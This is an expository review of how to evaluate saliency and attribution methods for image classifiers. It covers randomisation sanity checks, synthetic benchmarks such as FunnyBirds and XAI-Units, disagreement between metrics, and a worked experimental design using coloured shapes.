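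ResNet-50 reached 99.95% accuracy at detecting closed outlines after training on 14,000 pictures. People who saw two pictures for a tenth of a second each and had to say which contained the closed outline were right 88.39% of the time. Judged by accuracy alone, the network might seem to have grasped the concept better than they had.

The researchers then tested the network on 15 variants of the pictures without retraining it:

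| Accuracy of ResNet-50 | Variants |
|---|---|
| High (7 variants) | Curved outlines up to 100 pixels across; outlines with more segments; no distracting lines; distracting lines with one long and one short segment; extra open or dashed curves |
| Reduced (2) | Larger curved outlines; lines without soft grey edges |
| At or near chance (6) | Three changes of line width; two changes of line colour; dashed curved outlines |

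Each variant was tested with the decision threshold that gave the highest accuracy, so a shift in the network's scores cannot by itself explain the failures. People were right 90.52% of the time when the lines were white instead of black.

BagNet-33, the patch-based network that got close to 90% on the original pictures, is a version of ResNet-50 in which most of the 3-by-3 filters are replaced with 1-by-1 filters. Each unit in its last convolutional layer therefore depends on at most 33 by 33 pixels. The network scores each small patch and combines the scores, so one can see directly which patches counted, without an attribution method.

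Most patches scored near zero, but in open outlines BagNet-33 often found strong evidence at the free end of a short segment. The distracting lines lacked this cue because all their segments were at least 32 pixels long.

ResNet-50's results on the variant with uneven distracting lines are the reason to doubt that it depended heavily on the same cue. This variant hides the cue by putting short segments with free ends into both classes. BagNet failed on these pictures, while ResNet-50 did well. ResNet-50 may still have used the cue together with others. Its success also does not show that it followed outlines all the way round, because it might have used some other, unidentified local pattern.

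The task was meant to be solvable only by using the whole outline. If it were, a network that ignored the outline could score no better than 50%, and ResNet-50's 99.95% would prove that it used the outline. But BagNet, which uses only small patches, scored about 90%, so ResNet-50's score can prove at most that about one answer in ten depends on something beyond small patches.

### Maps that look right whatever the network has learned

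When an attribution method produces a poor map for a near-perfect network, researchers can reasonably blame the method. On many easy tasks, however, they are unlikely to see a poor map. For example, if the only object in an image is a red circle on a grey background, a map that highlights the circle looks right even if the network has learned nothing.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that can expose saliency maps that do not reflect what a network learned. The *model randomisation test* replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the map before and after. If the map stays the same, it does not depend on what the network learned. The *label randomisation test* trains a second network on the same pictures with shuffled labels. In the paper, these second networks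 were trained until they had memorised over 95% of the training labels, but they did no better than guessing on new pictures. A map that depends on the link between pictures and labels should differ between the two networks.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's scores by those of Grad-CAM. The maps from the two failing methods hardly changed even when every weight was random.

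The result for integrated gradients depended on how one compared the maps. In a network trained on ImageNet, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after several blocks of layers had received random weights. But the correlation between the old and new scores, with their signs included, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A person looking at the map could easily have missed how much the scores had changed.

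Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline image. MNIST digits are white on black, so with a black baseline that difference is zero for every background pixel. Those pixels score zero whatever the network has learned, so the map has the shape of the digit. The map also cannot show that a network relies on an empty area, such as the gap at the top of a 4 that distinguishes it from a 9.

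Convolution is another reason. Adebayo and colleagues consider a network with a single 3-by-3 filter, followed by ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is

gradient = Σ a_n w_n

The sum runs over the nine positions at which the filter covers the pixel. w_n is the weight that falls on the pixel, and a_n is 1 if the filter's output at that position is positive and 0 otherwise. In a uniform area, the values of a_n are the same around every pixel, so the gradient is the same everywhere. The values change at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the weights are random.

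### The reply to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a method can fail these tests because of the pictures, not because of a flaw in the method. An MNIST picture contains only one digit. If an untrained network's filters respond to the digit, correct maps of the untrained and trained networks will both highlight it, and so will look similar. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that something similar happens on ImageNet, where the object is often alone and in the centre.

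They describe the problem as confounding. The choice of task affects what a trained network learns, but also which pictures the researchers use to compare the maps. To separate these effects, they average over the tasks in which a picture x could occur:

effect of training = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Here S is the map, M_t is a network trained on task t, M′ is an untrained network and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the picture. The original test in effect considers only one task per picture. For a whole digit, Yona and Greenfeld added a second task, detecting whether the bottom half of the digit is missing. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for a network trained on this task and an untrained one.

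They also made two tasks from one set of pictures, each showing a digit with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition, and both reached 99% test accuracy. These are close to one-feature tasks, because the addition was chosen at random and the digit doesn't help predict it. The maps from guided backpropagation and from plain gradients highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. These maps differed visibly from those of an untrained network.

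In a version with photographs, each picture combined a photograph from one of five relevant classes, such as espresso, with one from one of five irrelevant classes, such as baboon. The trained ResNet-18 was right about 77% of the time, and its maps highlighted only the relevant photograph. Without that photograph, a classifier would be right about 20% of the time, so the network must have used it. But at 77% accuracy, swapping the irrelevant photograph could still change up to 46% of the answers. At 99% accuracy, the limit is 2%. This is an advantage of the easy task, where near-perfect accuracy shows that the network uses one object and almost ignores the other.

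The evidence is limited to two attribution methods and to example maps that the researchers compared by eye. It does show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. Chaszczewicz likewise concludes that a failed randomisation test is a result about a combination of method, model and task. But if a trained and an untrained network produce the same map on ordinary digits, that map gives no information about the training, even if guided backpropagation is informative elsewhere.

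Both methods pass the revised test, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge this and suggest that passing may be too weak a requirement to distinguish between the many existing methods.

### Accuracy too high to rank networks

Easy tasks take little compute to train on, so researchers can train many networks and see how much the basis for decisions varies from one to another, as Apicella and colleagues did with their pools of 100 networks. But when nearly every network is nearly perfect, accuracy cannot be used to rank them. On 10,000 test pictures, a network with 99.9% accuracy makes about 10 mistakes and one with 99.8% makes about 20. If the mistakes are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen.

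In *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, Kumar (2025) trained very small, fully connected networks to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits, from 0 and 1 (the easiest pair) to 4 and 9 (the hardest). Each network had one hidden layer of 2 to 64 units. Kumar repeated every experiment with three random seeds and measured performance by F1, a score that reaches 1 only if the classifier makes no mistakes.

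Networks with four hidden units could tell 0 from 1 nearly perfectly, so accuracy on this task could not be used to distinguish them from networks with 64. Most networks' accuracy did not drop noticeably even after Kumar deleted the 99% of their weights closest to zero. Size mattered more on harder tests. Telling 4 from 9 reliably took 12 to 24 units, and when he added noise to those pictures, networks with 64 units did better than networks with 24 at every noise level.

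Kumar also made saliency maps for the 4-and-9 task. For a correctly classified 4, the map was brightest on the vertical stem and the horizontal bar, which he takes as confirmation that the network had learned meaningful parts of the digit. This is weak evidence, because the picture contains nothing but strokes. In a 4 that the network mistook for a 9, the bar received little weight, which Kumar calls a "smoking gun". That is more interesting, because the map differs from what the picture alone would suggest, but it is one example. Erasing the bar from many 4s and recording the change in output would have directly tested whether the network relies on it. Kumar acknowledges that his results may not hold for CNNs or for more realistic pictures.

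### From simple pictures to photographs

There is sound logic behind counting a failure in a simple case against a method in general. Zhang and colleagues consider the claim that a method's faithfulness is at least γ for every model in some class. The claim is false if faithfulness falls below γ for even one model in the class, but finding a model where it doesn't leaves all the others untested.

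In one test, researchers set a network's weights by hand so that it counted the pixels of each colour, which made every pixel in a patch of one colour equally important. On artificial pictures, DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP, correctly highlighted the patches but gave positive scores to some pixels and negative scores to similar pixels nearby. It made the same error on real photographs.

Some failures, however, depend on details of the simple case. Funke and colleagues describe earlier work in which CNNs of up to six layers had trouble learning to tell whether two shapes were the same. Others cited this as a limit of all networks without feedback connections. But a ResNet-50 that had no feedback connections and was pretrained on ImageNet later exceeded 90% accuracy on all 23 problems in the original test.

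Most users of attribution methods also want to know whether the method that did best on simple pictures will do best on theirs. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) compared 14 methods on eight datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. They scored each method's maps mainly by masking pixels and recording the change in the network's output. Most methods beat a random map on nearly every score for small greyscale pictures, but on large photographs some did well on one group of scores and others on another.

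The ranking of two methods could also reverse from one dataset to another. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference image, and DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's results over several reference images. On MNIST, DeepLIFT scored better than DeepSHAP for most images on almost all measures, but on ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better for 60–80% of images on most measures. The networks also differed, with a small CNN for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet, so the images may not be the only cause of the reversal.

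*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) reports an even clearer reversal between ImageNet and FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds with interchangeable parts. The figures are rank correlations between the importance a method gave each part of a picture and the effect of changing that part. The table includes RISE, which covers random areas of the picture many times and averages the results.

| Method | FunnyBirds | ImageNet |
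|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.302 | 0.179 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.271 | 0.242 |
| A variant of integrated gradients | 0.200 | 0.295 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.197 | 0.341 |

The ranking on ImageNet is the exact reverse of the ranking on FunnyBirds, but the tests differed as well as the images. The FunnyBirds test replaced parts of a bird's body, while the ImageNet test deleted square patches. The ImageNet test comes from *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), which used it to rank 23 attribution methods and found that integrated gradients can do better than methods that perturb the image.

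Harder tasks have this problem too. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) ranked eight attribution methods on satellite images, food, scenes and ImageNet photographs, using six types of CNN. It counted two rankings as strongly correlated if their rank correlation was above 0.8. Only 5 of 18 comparisons met that threshold when just the dataset changed, and only 2 of 18 did when just the network changed. LRP came last for one network on ImageNet but did much better for two others on the same dataset. The rankings stayed nearly the same only between different stages of one network's training. A threshold of 0.8 is strict for eight methods, so some of the other rankings may still have been fairly similar. Even so, testing a method on someone else's photographs is not a safe substitute for testing it on one's own network and data.

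Some findings carry over from simple pictures. Lei You's method, DECAF, takes two versions of a picture that differ in one feature and gradually reveals both, starting from the same uninformative image, while tracking the difference between the network's outputs for the two. The part of this difference that points the same way as the final difference counts as evidence that the network relies on the feature.

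You first tested this on rendered scenes in which an object's shape and the colour of the wall could both indicate the class. Across 52 stages of training, the evidence for the wall minus the evidence for the shape correlated at 0.936 with how much the networks' performance fell when the link between wall and class was reversed. On photographs, with 72 networks, the same measure predicted which pictures a change of background would disrupt, with an AUROC of 0.930. Comparing the outputs for the two finished pictures did better, at 0.960, but it had an advantage because You had defined a disruption by the change in output between finished pictures.

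## Designing controlled datasets and evaluations for explanation methods

Researchers test an attribution method by comparing its maps with a reference map that marks what a correct explanation should highlight, usually called the *ground truth*. Despite its name, the reference map is itself a claim about the network, and researchers need a reason to believe it.

### What counts as ground truth

Researchers use the term for three things: the pixels a person considers important (such as a tumour outlined by a radiologist), the pixels that determine the correct label, and the pixels that a particular network relies on. Only a reference of the last kind can show whether a map is faithful. DFKI, a German AI research centre, notes in its catalogue of evaluation methods that comparing a map with human annotations tests plausibility. A reference based on how the data were generated can test faithfulness,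 but only if the data allow exactly one rationale. The red circles and blue squares do not meet that condition, because a network can use colour, shape or both.

Most benchmarks for explanation methods derive the correct explanation from the design of their data. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews 16 image benchmarks that include reference maps. Twelve are based on the assumption that a network trained to detect an element will rely on that element, so the map should highlight it. Three specify in advance how much each element should matter. In one of these, the class depends on whether a circle or a square covers more area, so the circle's pixels should have positive scores and the square's negative ones. Only one of the 16 measures how the network's output changes when part of the image is removed.

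There are four main ways to justify a reference map:

| What researchers do | Why they trust the reference | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Generate every picture artificially | Nothing else in the picture should predict the label | The network may use only part of the object, or pixels outside it |
| Remove one part at a time | The network's output changes | Redundant parts can all score zero |
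| Insert a feature into photographs | High accuracy is impossible without it | The proof covers a region, not individual pixels |
| Set the network's weights by hand | They wrote the calculation themselves | Trained networks may behave differently |

### Fully synthetic images

CLEVR-XAI consists of computer-generated scenes of simple three-dimensional objects and questions about them. The designers chose the questions so that they would know which objects matter. For the question "What colour is the small sphere?", the reference mask covers the small sphere. One score is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the mask, and another is the share of the pixels with the highest attribution that do. However, a network may have to compare the small sphere with a larger one to find it, so a map that highlights both spheres could be faithful and still lose points.

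Gjølbye and colleagues tested their correction for suppressors on XAI-TRIS, a set of 40,000 pictures, each 64 by 64 pixels. Each picture combines noise with one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris. In the simplest version, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other. In another version, both shapes appear in every picture, each with a positive or negative sign, and the class depends on the combination of signs. Neither shape alone determines the class, so an accurate network has to use both. In a third version, the shapes also vary in position and rotation.

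The reference marks the pixels of the tetrominoes, but a network does not always have to rely on them. In the simplest version, a network could use only the top left corner and output "L" whenever it is empty. In versions with smoothed noise, the pixels beside a tetromino share much of the noise on top of it, so they can act as suppressors. Those pixels affect the output, but the reference marks them as irrelevant.

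The shapes on *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds have a similar problem. Domeniconi and colleagues ruled out the background as a source of information about the class, but their six classes include both filled and empty shapes. To tell an empty circle from a filled one, a network may use the pixels inside the outline, which show only background when the circle is empty. If the reference marks only the outline as relevant, an explanation map that correctly highlights the interior will look wrong.

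### Removing one part at a time

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) judges explanations by comparing them with the network's measured behaviour. The dataset has 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures of 50 artificial bird species, which differ in their beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. To measure how much a part matters, the researchers remove it, fill the gap with the background behind it, and record how far the network's output falls.

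Two features of the dataset make this a cleaner test than cutting pieces out of photographs. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so the network has been trained on pictures like the edited ones. Because every complete bird has all five parts, removing a part never turns a bird into another valid species.

This kind of reference doesn't require an accurate network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applied the same method to black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, using a ResNet-50 with an F1 score of only 0.89. They point out that removing a wing has a well-defined effect even when the network names the wrong species.

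The reference handles redundant parts poorly, as with the "red or circle" rule. If a network can recognise a species from either its wings or its tail, the reference gives both a score of zero, and a map that marks both as important loses points. *FunnyBirds* partly addresses this with a separate score for whether the parts a map highlights are sufficient to identify the species. Testing every combination of the five parts would take 2⁵ = 32 versions of each bird.

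The reference also gives every pixel in a part the same score, so it cannot show whether the network uses the whole beak or only its tip. Like deletion scores, it favours attribution methods that themselves remove parts of the picture.

### Features inserted into photographs

Of the four approaches, only Zhou and colleagues' method of altering photographs with randomly flipped labels lets researchers prove from accuracy alone that an ordinary trained network relies on the alteration. But the proof doesn't show which part of the altered region the network uses, so a map that highlighted a single letter of a watermark could still be correct.

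An attribution map can also highlight a watermark only because the watermark is conspicuous. Zhou and colleagues suggest a complementary test that adds something unrelated to the label, such as a white border around randomly chosen pictures. As a network becomes more accurate, the border should receive less of the attribution.

Other benchmarks arrange unaltered photographs in a grid. If one quarter of the grid contains a dog and the others contain different classes, the map for "dog" should fall mostly in that quarter. Researchers can build these grids from their own pictures and use them with an existing network. In the review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, only five of the 16 benchmarks could be adapted to a user's own data, and all five used grids. A grid also doesn't assume that the network relies on the dog itself, because highlighting grass or a lead in the same quarter counts as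 correct. But in an ordinary network, the score for "dog" may also depend on the other quarters. One of the benchmarks modifies the network to prevent this.

### A network that counts colours

Zhang and colleagues set their network's weights themselves, so they did not have to infer what it had learned. The network identifies the most common colour among several coloured patches. It does this in four steps, using the same operations as an ordinary CNN.

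The first step detects whether a whole number x is greater than i:

I_>i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

If x is greater than i, the two inner terms differ by exactly 1. Otherwise both are zero. Subtracting two of these detectors gives one that recognises a single number N:

I_N(x) = ReLU(I_>N−1(x) − I_>N(x))

The second step combines three number detectors into a detector for one colour, with red, green and blue values R, G and B:

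C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

For the orange (255, 127, 0), a matching pixel gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. A pixel with values (255, 127, 1) matches in only two channels, so it gives 1 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 0.

In the third step, convolutional layers add up the 1s across the picture, so the score for orange is the number of orange pixels. In the fourth, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

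Every orange pixel raises the score for orange by exactly 1. Pixels of the other patch colours raise competing scores and so lower the probability of orange. If orange has the highest score, the reference assigns +1 to orange pixels, −1 to pixels of the other patch colours and 0 to the background.

Even this reference depends on a convention. Zhang and colleagues define importance by what happens when a pixel takes on the background colour, so a background pixel gets a zero. But turning that pixel orange would also raise the score for orange, so the background matters in that sense.

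To imitate how trained networks can respond unpredictably to unfamiliar pictures, the researchers also added units that switch on for any colour outside the dataset and connected them at random to the part of the network that counts. This made the choice of baseline critical. Integrated gradients passed the researchers' test when its baseline was the background colour, a very dark grey (20, 20, 20), but failed with pure black, which looks almost the same. Occlusion was just as sensitive to the baseline. LIME passed with one program for dividing the picture into patches and failed with another. Grad-CAM passed only when the researchers judged it on positive contributions and blurred the reference to match its coarse maps.

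The network also gave Zhang and colleagues a way to check deletion scores and similar measures. They ranked eight attribution methods by how well their maps matched the reference, then by three scores that alter the picture and record the change in output. The table shows how closely the rankings agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none:

| Score | Unpredictable response to new colours | No response to new colours |
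|---|---|---|
| Insertion (add pixels in order of importance) | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion (remove pixels in order of importance) | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N (alter random sets of pixels) | 0.65 | 0.81 |

These figures are rough because they cover only eight methods. But all three scores were less reliable when the network reacted unpredictably to new colours, which suggests that the scores can partly measure how a network responds to strange pictures.

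### Unit tests for explanations

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides a collection of small hand-built networks, each with one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test in programming checks a single function. In one network, some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the softmax probabilities and should receive no attribution. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the popular software library Captum, had an average error of 62.9 on this network. With the procedure from the original DeepLIFT paper, the error fell to zero. The fault was in Captum's implementation, and it would have been hard to notice with a trained network whose correct attributions were unknown.

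Hand-built networks can also mislead researchers about how a method performs on trained ones. Another of the networks works like an extended version of "red or circle", giving a positive answer if any of its inputs is true. Multiplying each input by its gradient gave a mean squared error of 3.287 on this network but only 0.066 on networks trained to do the same task. For integrated gradients, the errors were 0.000 on the hand-built network and 0.034 on the trained ones. The first method therefore failed largely because of how the researchers had wired the network.

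When some inputs cancelled the effect of others, integrated gradients again had a lower error on a trained network (0.060) than on the hand-built version (0.175). Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients become zero. A hand-built network can show that a method sometimes fails, but not how often it will fail in practice.

### Why benchmarks disagree about the best method

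The 16 benchmarks in the 2026 review together tested 32 explanation methods. Researchers built the benchmarks partly to resolve disagreements between explanation methods, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found no consensus about which method was best. The benchmarks use different pictures and networks, and most of the papers that introduced them do not compare their approach with earlier ones.

Even a single benchmark can give contradictory rankings. On the bird silhouettes, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared six methods against the same reference, using several scores. *Similarity* measures how much two maps overlap after each is scaled to the same total, and is 1 if they are identical. The AUC measures how well a map separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, and a random map would score 0.5.

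| Method | Similarity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

LIME comes last on similarity and first on AUC. The researchers attribute this to LIME and KernelSHAP first dividing the picture into patches, which separates the white bird from the black background. That is enough for a high AUC, but the low similarity shows that the methods do not divide the credit correctly among the bird's parts. A researcher's conclusion about LIME could therefore depend on which metric they reported. None of the methods did well on similarity, and for the three based on gradients, the standard deviation between pictures was about 0.43, so the average is a poor guide to the score of any one map.

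Results for integrated gradients also vary widely. The method matched the reference exactly on several of the networks in *XAI-Units*, failed on the colour-counting network when the baseline was black, and scored little better than chance by AUC on the silhouettes. Each result depends on a particular network, baseline, reference and score, so the results are compatible, but they do not establish whether integrated gradients is faithful in general.

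Useless maps can also do well on some scores. The widely used Average Drop multiplies a picture by its attribution map and measures how much the network's confidence falls. A map that gives every pixel a score of 1 leaves the picture unchanged and gets a perfect result. Domeniconi and colleagues tried a map set to 0.5 everywhere except one pixel at 0 and one at 1. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, this map did about as well as real ones, both on Average Drop and on ADCC, a combined score that includes it. ROAD, which compares the effect of altering the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels, correctly gave it a low score.

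The researchers then checked which scores agreed best with reference maps. Average Drop had the weakest correlation with them on both the *Where's Waldo?* pictures and *FunnyBirds*. The researchers' own ARCC, which replaces Average Drop with ROAD in the combined score, had the strongest correlation on the *Where's Waldo?* pictures. On *FunnyBirds*, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well. These results are useful evidence against Average Drop, although the evidence from the *Where's Waldo?* pictures depends on the assumption that the networks used the whole figure.

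### Blaming the map or the network

If an attribution map does not match the reference, either the attribution method or the assumption about the network may be wrong. In an experiment that illustrates this difficulty, Lee and colleagues placed shapes and pictures of dinosaurs on textured backgrounds and measured how much of the attribution fell on the object. They used a balanced dataset, in which every object appeared equally often with every background, and an imbalanced one, in which some objects tended to appear with particular backgrounds.

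| Network | Balanced: attribution on the object | Imbalanced: attribution on the object |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 94–96% | 50–53% |
| Vision transformer | 68–71% | 49–58% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the CNN learned to rely on the background in the imbalanced dataset, and that the attribution maps reflect this. That is plausible, but the maps are the main evidence for what the network relied on, so they cannot also be evidence of their own accuracy. The figures for the vision transformer are harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that it tends to focus less on local patterns than a CNN does, but the maps may instead be less accurate for transformers. Swapping the backgrounds and measuring the change in output would help distinguish between these explanations.

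### Design choices, in order

Researchers can avoid most of these problems if they make the following choices in order, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

1. State the claim. "LIME is faithful" is too vague to test. "LIME gives a watermark at least 20 percentage points more of the attribution in CNNs that rely on it than in CNNs that ignore it" can turn out to be false. A precise claim also determines what kind of reference the test needs, and whether a map has to get the location, the size or the sign of each contribution right.

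2. List the features that could inform the label. The list should include unintended ones, such as position, area, brightness and the absence of a mark. A network restricted to small patches can help to find features the designers have missed, as it did with the closed and open outlines.

3. Remove redundancy, so that accuracy can show which feature a network uses. Designers can vary one of the redundant features at random, or reassign labels as Zhou and colleagues did. Researchers who want to study redundancy itself have to keep it, but they then need to measure reliance separately in every network.

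4. Verify reliance by intervention before scoring any map. Otherwise, researchers who see a disappointing map may be tempted to decide that the network must have used something else. They should change features together as well as one at a time, and record changes in the scores as well as in the predicted class.

5. Include controls. Networks for which the feature was uninformative during training show how a map looks when there was nothing to learn from the feature. Untrained networks show what the architecture alone produces, and an edge filter shows what the picture alone produces.

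6. Train several networks with different seeds, because equally accurate networks may have different decision bases. Suppose researchers train five networks that use a feature and five that ignore it. If the maps were unrelated to this difference, the chance that all five networks in the first group would score higher than all five in the second would be only 1 in 252. With three in each group, it would be 1 in 20.

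7. Score each map against the pooled region, which covers every place where any version of the feature could appear, since a network may respond to a missing mark. Researchers should choose the scores in advance and try them on a useless map, such as one with the same value almost everywhere.

8. Report accuracy for each combination of features. An overall figure can be the same for networks that follow different rules.

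Controls matter most when several hypotheses about what maps highlight predict the same map. Clark and colleagues stated what each hypothesis would predict before they looked at the maps of their cat and dog networks. If maps highlight informative features, the watermark should stand out mainly in maps from networks trained on data where it predicted the class. If they highlight unfamiliar features, it should stand out mainly in maps from networks that had never seen a watermark. If they highlight conspicuous features, it should stand out in maps from all the networks, but only for pictures that contain it.

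The last prediction fitted best, but without the control networks, all three explanations would have fitted the high scores on the watermark.

Researchers also have to check the controls by intervention, because a network that never saw a watermark in training may still react to one.

### A worked design with circles and squares

We can turn the running example into a test of this kind. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

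The claim to be tested is that an attribution method gives a coloured object a share of the attribution at least 20 percentage points higher in networks that rely on its colour than in networks that ignore it. The designers cannot test this with the original pictures, because a figure's colour and shape occupy the same part of the picture. They therefore use pictures that each contain a grey circle or square and, elsewhere, a red or blue triangle, both at random positions. A "red circle" now means a grey circle accompanied by a red triangle.

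The designers make equal numbers of all four combinations and train three groups of five networks on the same pictures, changing only the labels:

- By shape: class 1 if the figure is a circle.
- By colour: class 1 if the triangle is red.
- By both: class 1 only if the figure is a circle and the triangle is red.

The test set has 250 pictures of each combination. The table shows how many a network would get right, depending on the labels and on the rule it had learned:

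| Labels | Network's rule for class 1 | Red circles | Red squares | Blue circles | Blue squares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By shape | Circle | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |
| By shape | Red | 250 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 500 |
| By shape | Red and circle | 250 | 250 | 0 | 250 | 750 |
| By colour | Circle | 250 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 500 |
| By colour | Red | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |
| By colour | Red and circle | 250 | 0 | 250 | 250 | 750 |
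| By both | Circle | 250 | 250 | 0 | 250 | 750 |
| By both | Red | 250 | 0 | 250 | 250 | 750 |
| By both | Red and circle | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |

When both features determine the label, a network that ignores colour and one that ignores shape each classify 750 pictures correctly, so only the separate columns for each combination distinguish them. If a network makes no mistakes on the 250 pictures of one combination, its error rate for that combination is below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence.

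Near-perfect accuracy is now strong evidence that a classifier relies on the features that determine the labels. A classifier that does not use the triangle's colour has an expected accuracy of at most 50% when the labels depend on colour alone, and at most 75% when they depend on both colour and shape. The same limits apply to a classifier that does not use shape when the labels depend on shape alone or on both features.

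Before looking at any maps, the researchers confirm this by changing each test picture in two ways. They recolour the triangle, and separately they swap the circle for a square or the square for a circle. If the networks have learned the intended rules, the predicted class should change in these shares of the pictures:

| Network's rule | Triangle recoloured | Figure swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0% | 100% |
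| Red | 100% | 0% |
| Red and circle | 50% | 50% |

The networks in the last row require both features, so changing only one feature of a blue square leaves the answer the same. Correctly calculated maps can therefore disagree on blue squares, as they did for the "red or circle" rule. The researchers should report blue squares separately for this group and should not use them to decide which method is better.

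### Results that would support, refute or leave open the claim

For each map, the researchers calculate the triangle's share of the attribution that falls on the two objects:

triangle's share = attribution on the triangle / (attribution on the triangle + attribution on the figure)

They use absolute values. They also count the whole area a square would cover as part of the figure, even when the figure is a circle, because a network may recognise the circle by its missing corners.

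Suppose an edge filter gives the triangle a share of 70%, because its colour stands out more than the grey figure. The table shows three possible results, with the range of average shares across the five networks in each group:

| Networks that rely on colour | Networks that rely on shape | Untrained networks | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–95% | 5–15% | 60–75% | Supported |
| 68–73% | 67–72% | 66–74% | Refuted |
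| 50–90% | 35–80% | 55–80% | Open |

In the first result, the maps change with the networks' decision basis, although the pictures are the same. In the second, the triangle gets about 70% of the attribution for every network, as it does from the edge filter. A researcher who had trained only networks that rely on colour might have thought the method worked, because the maps gave most of the attribution to the correct object. In the third, the ranges overlap so much that the true difference could be above or below 20 points, and testing more networks might show which.

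The claim also remains unresolved if a network has not learned the rule its labels were meant to teach. Suppose a network trained on shape labels gets every blue circle wrong and everything else right. The accuracy table suggests that it follows "red and circle", so a map that highlights the triangle may be correct. The researchers can train a replacement or move the network to the group that matches its measured reliance, provided they choose between these options before seeing its maps.

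The same is true of networks trained only on red circles and blue squares. A triangle's share of 90% could be evidence for the method, if the networks follow colour, or against it, if they follow shape. The researchers can't tell which until they test the networks on blue circles and red squares.
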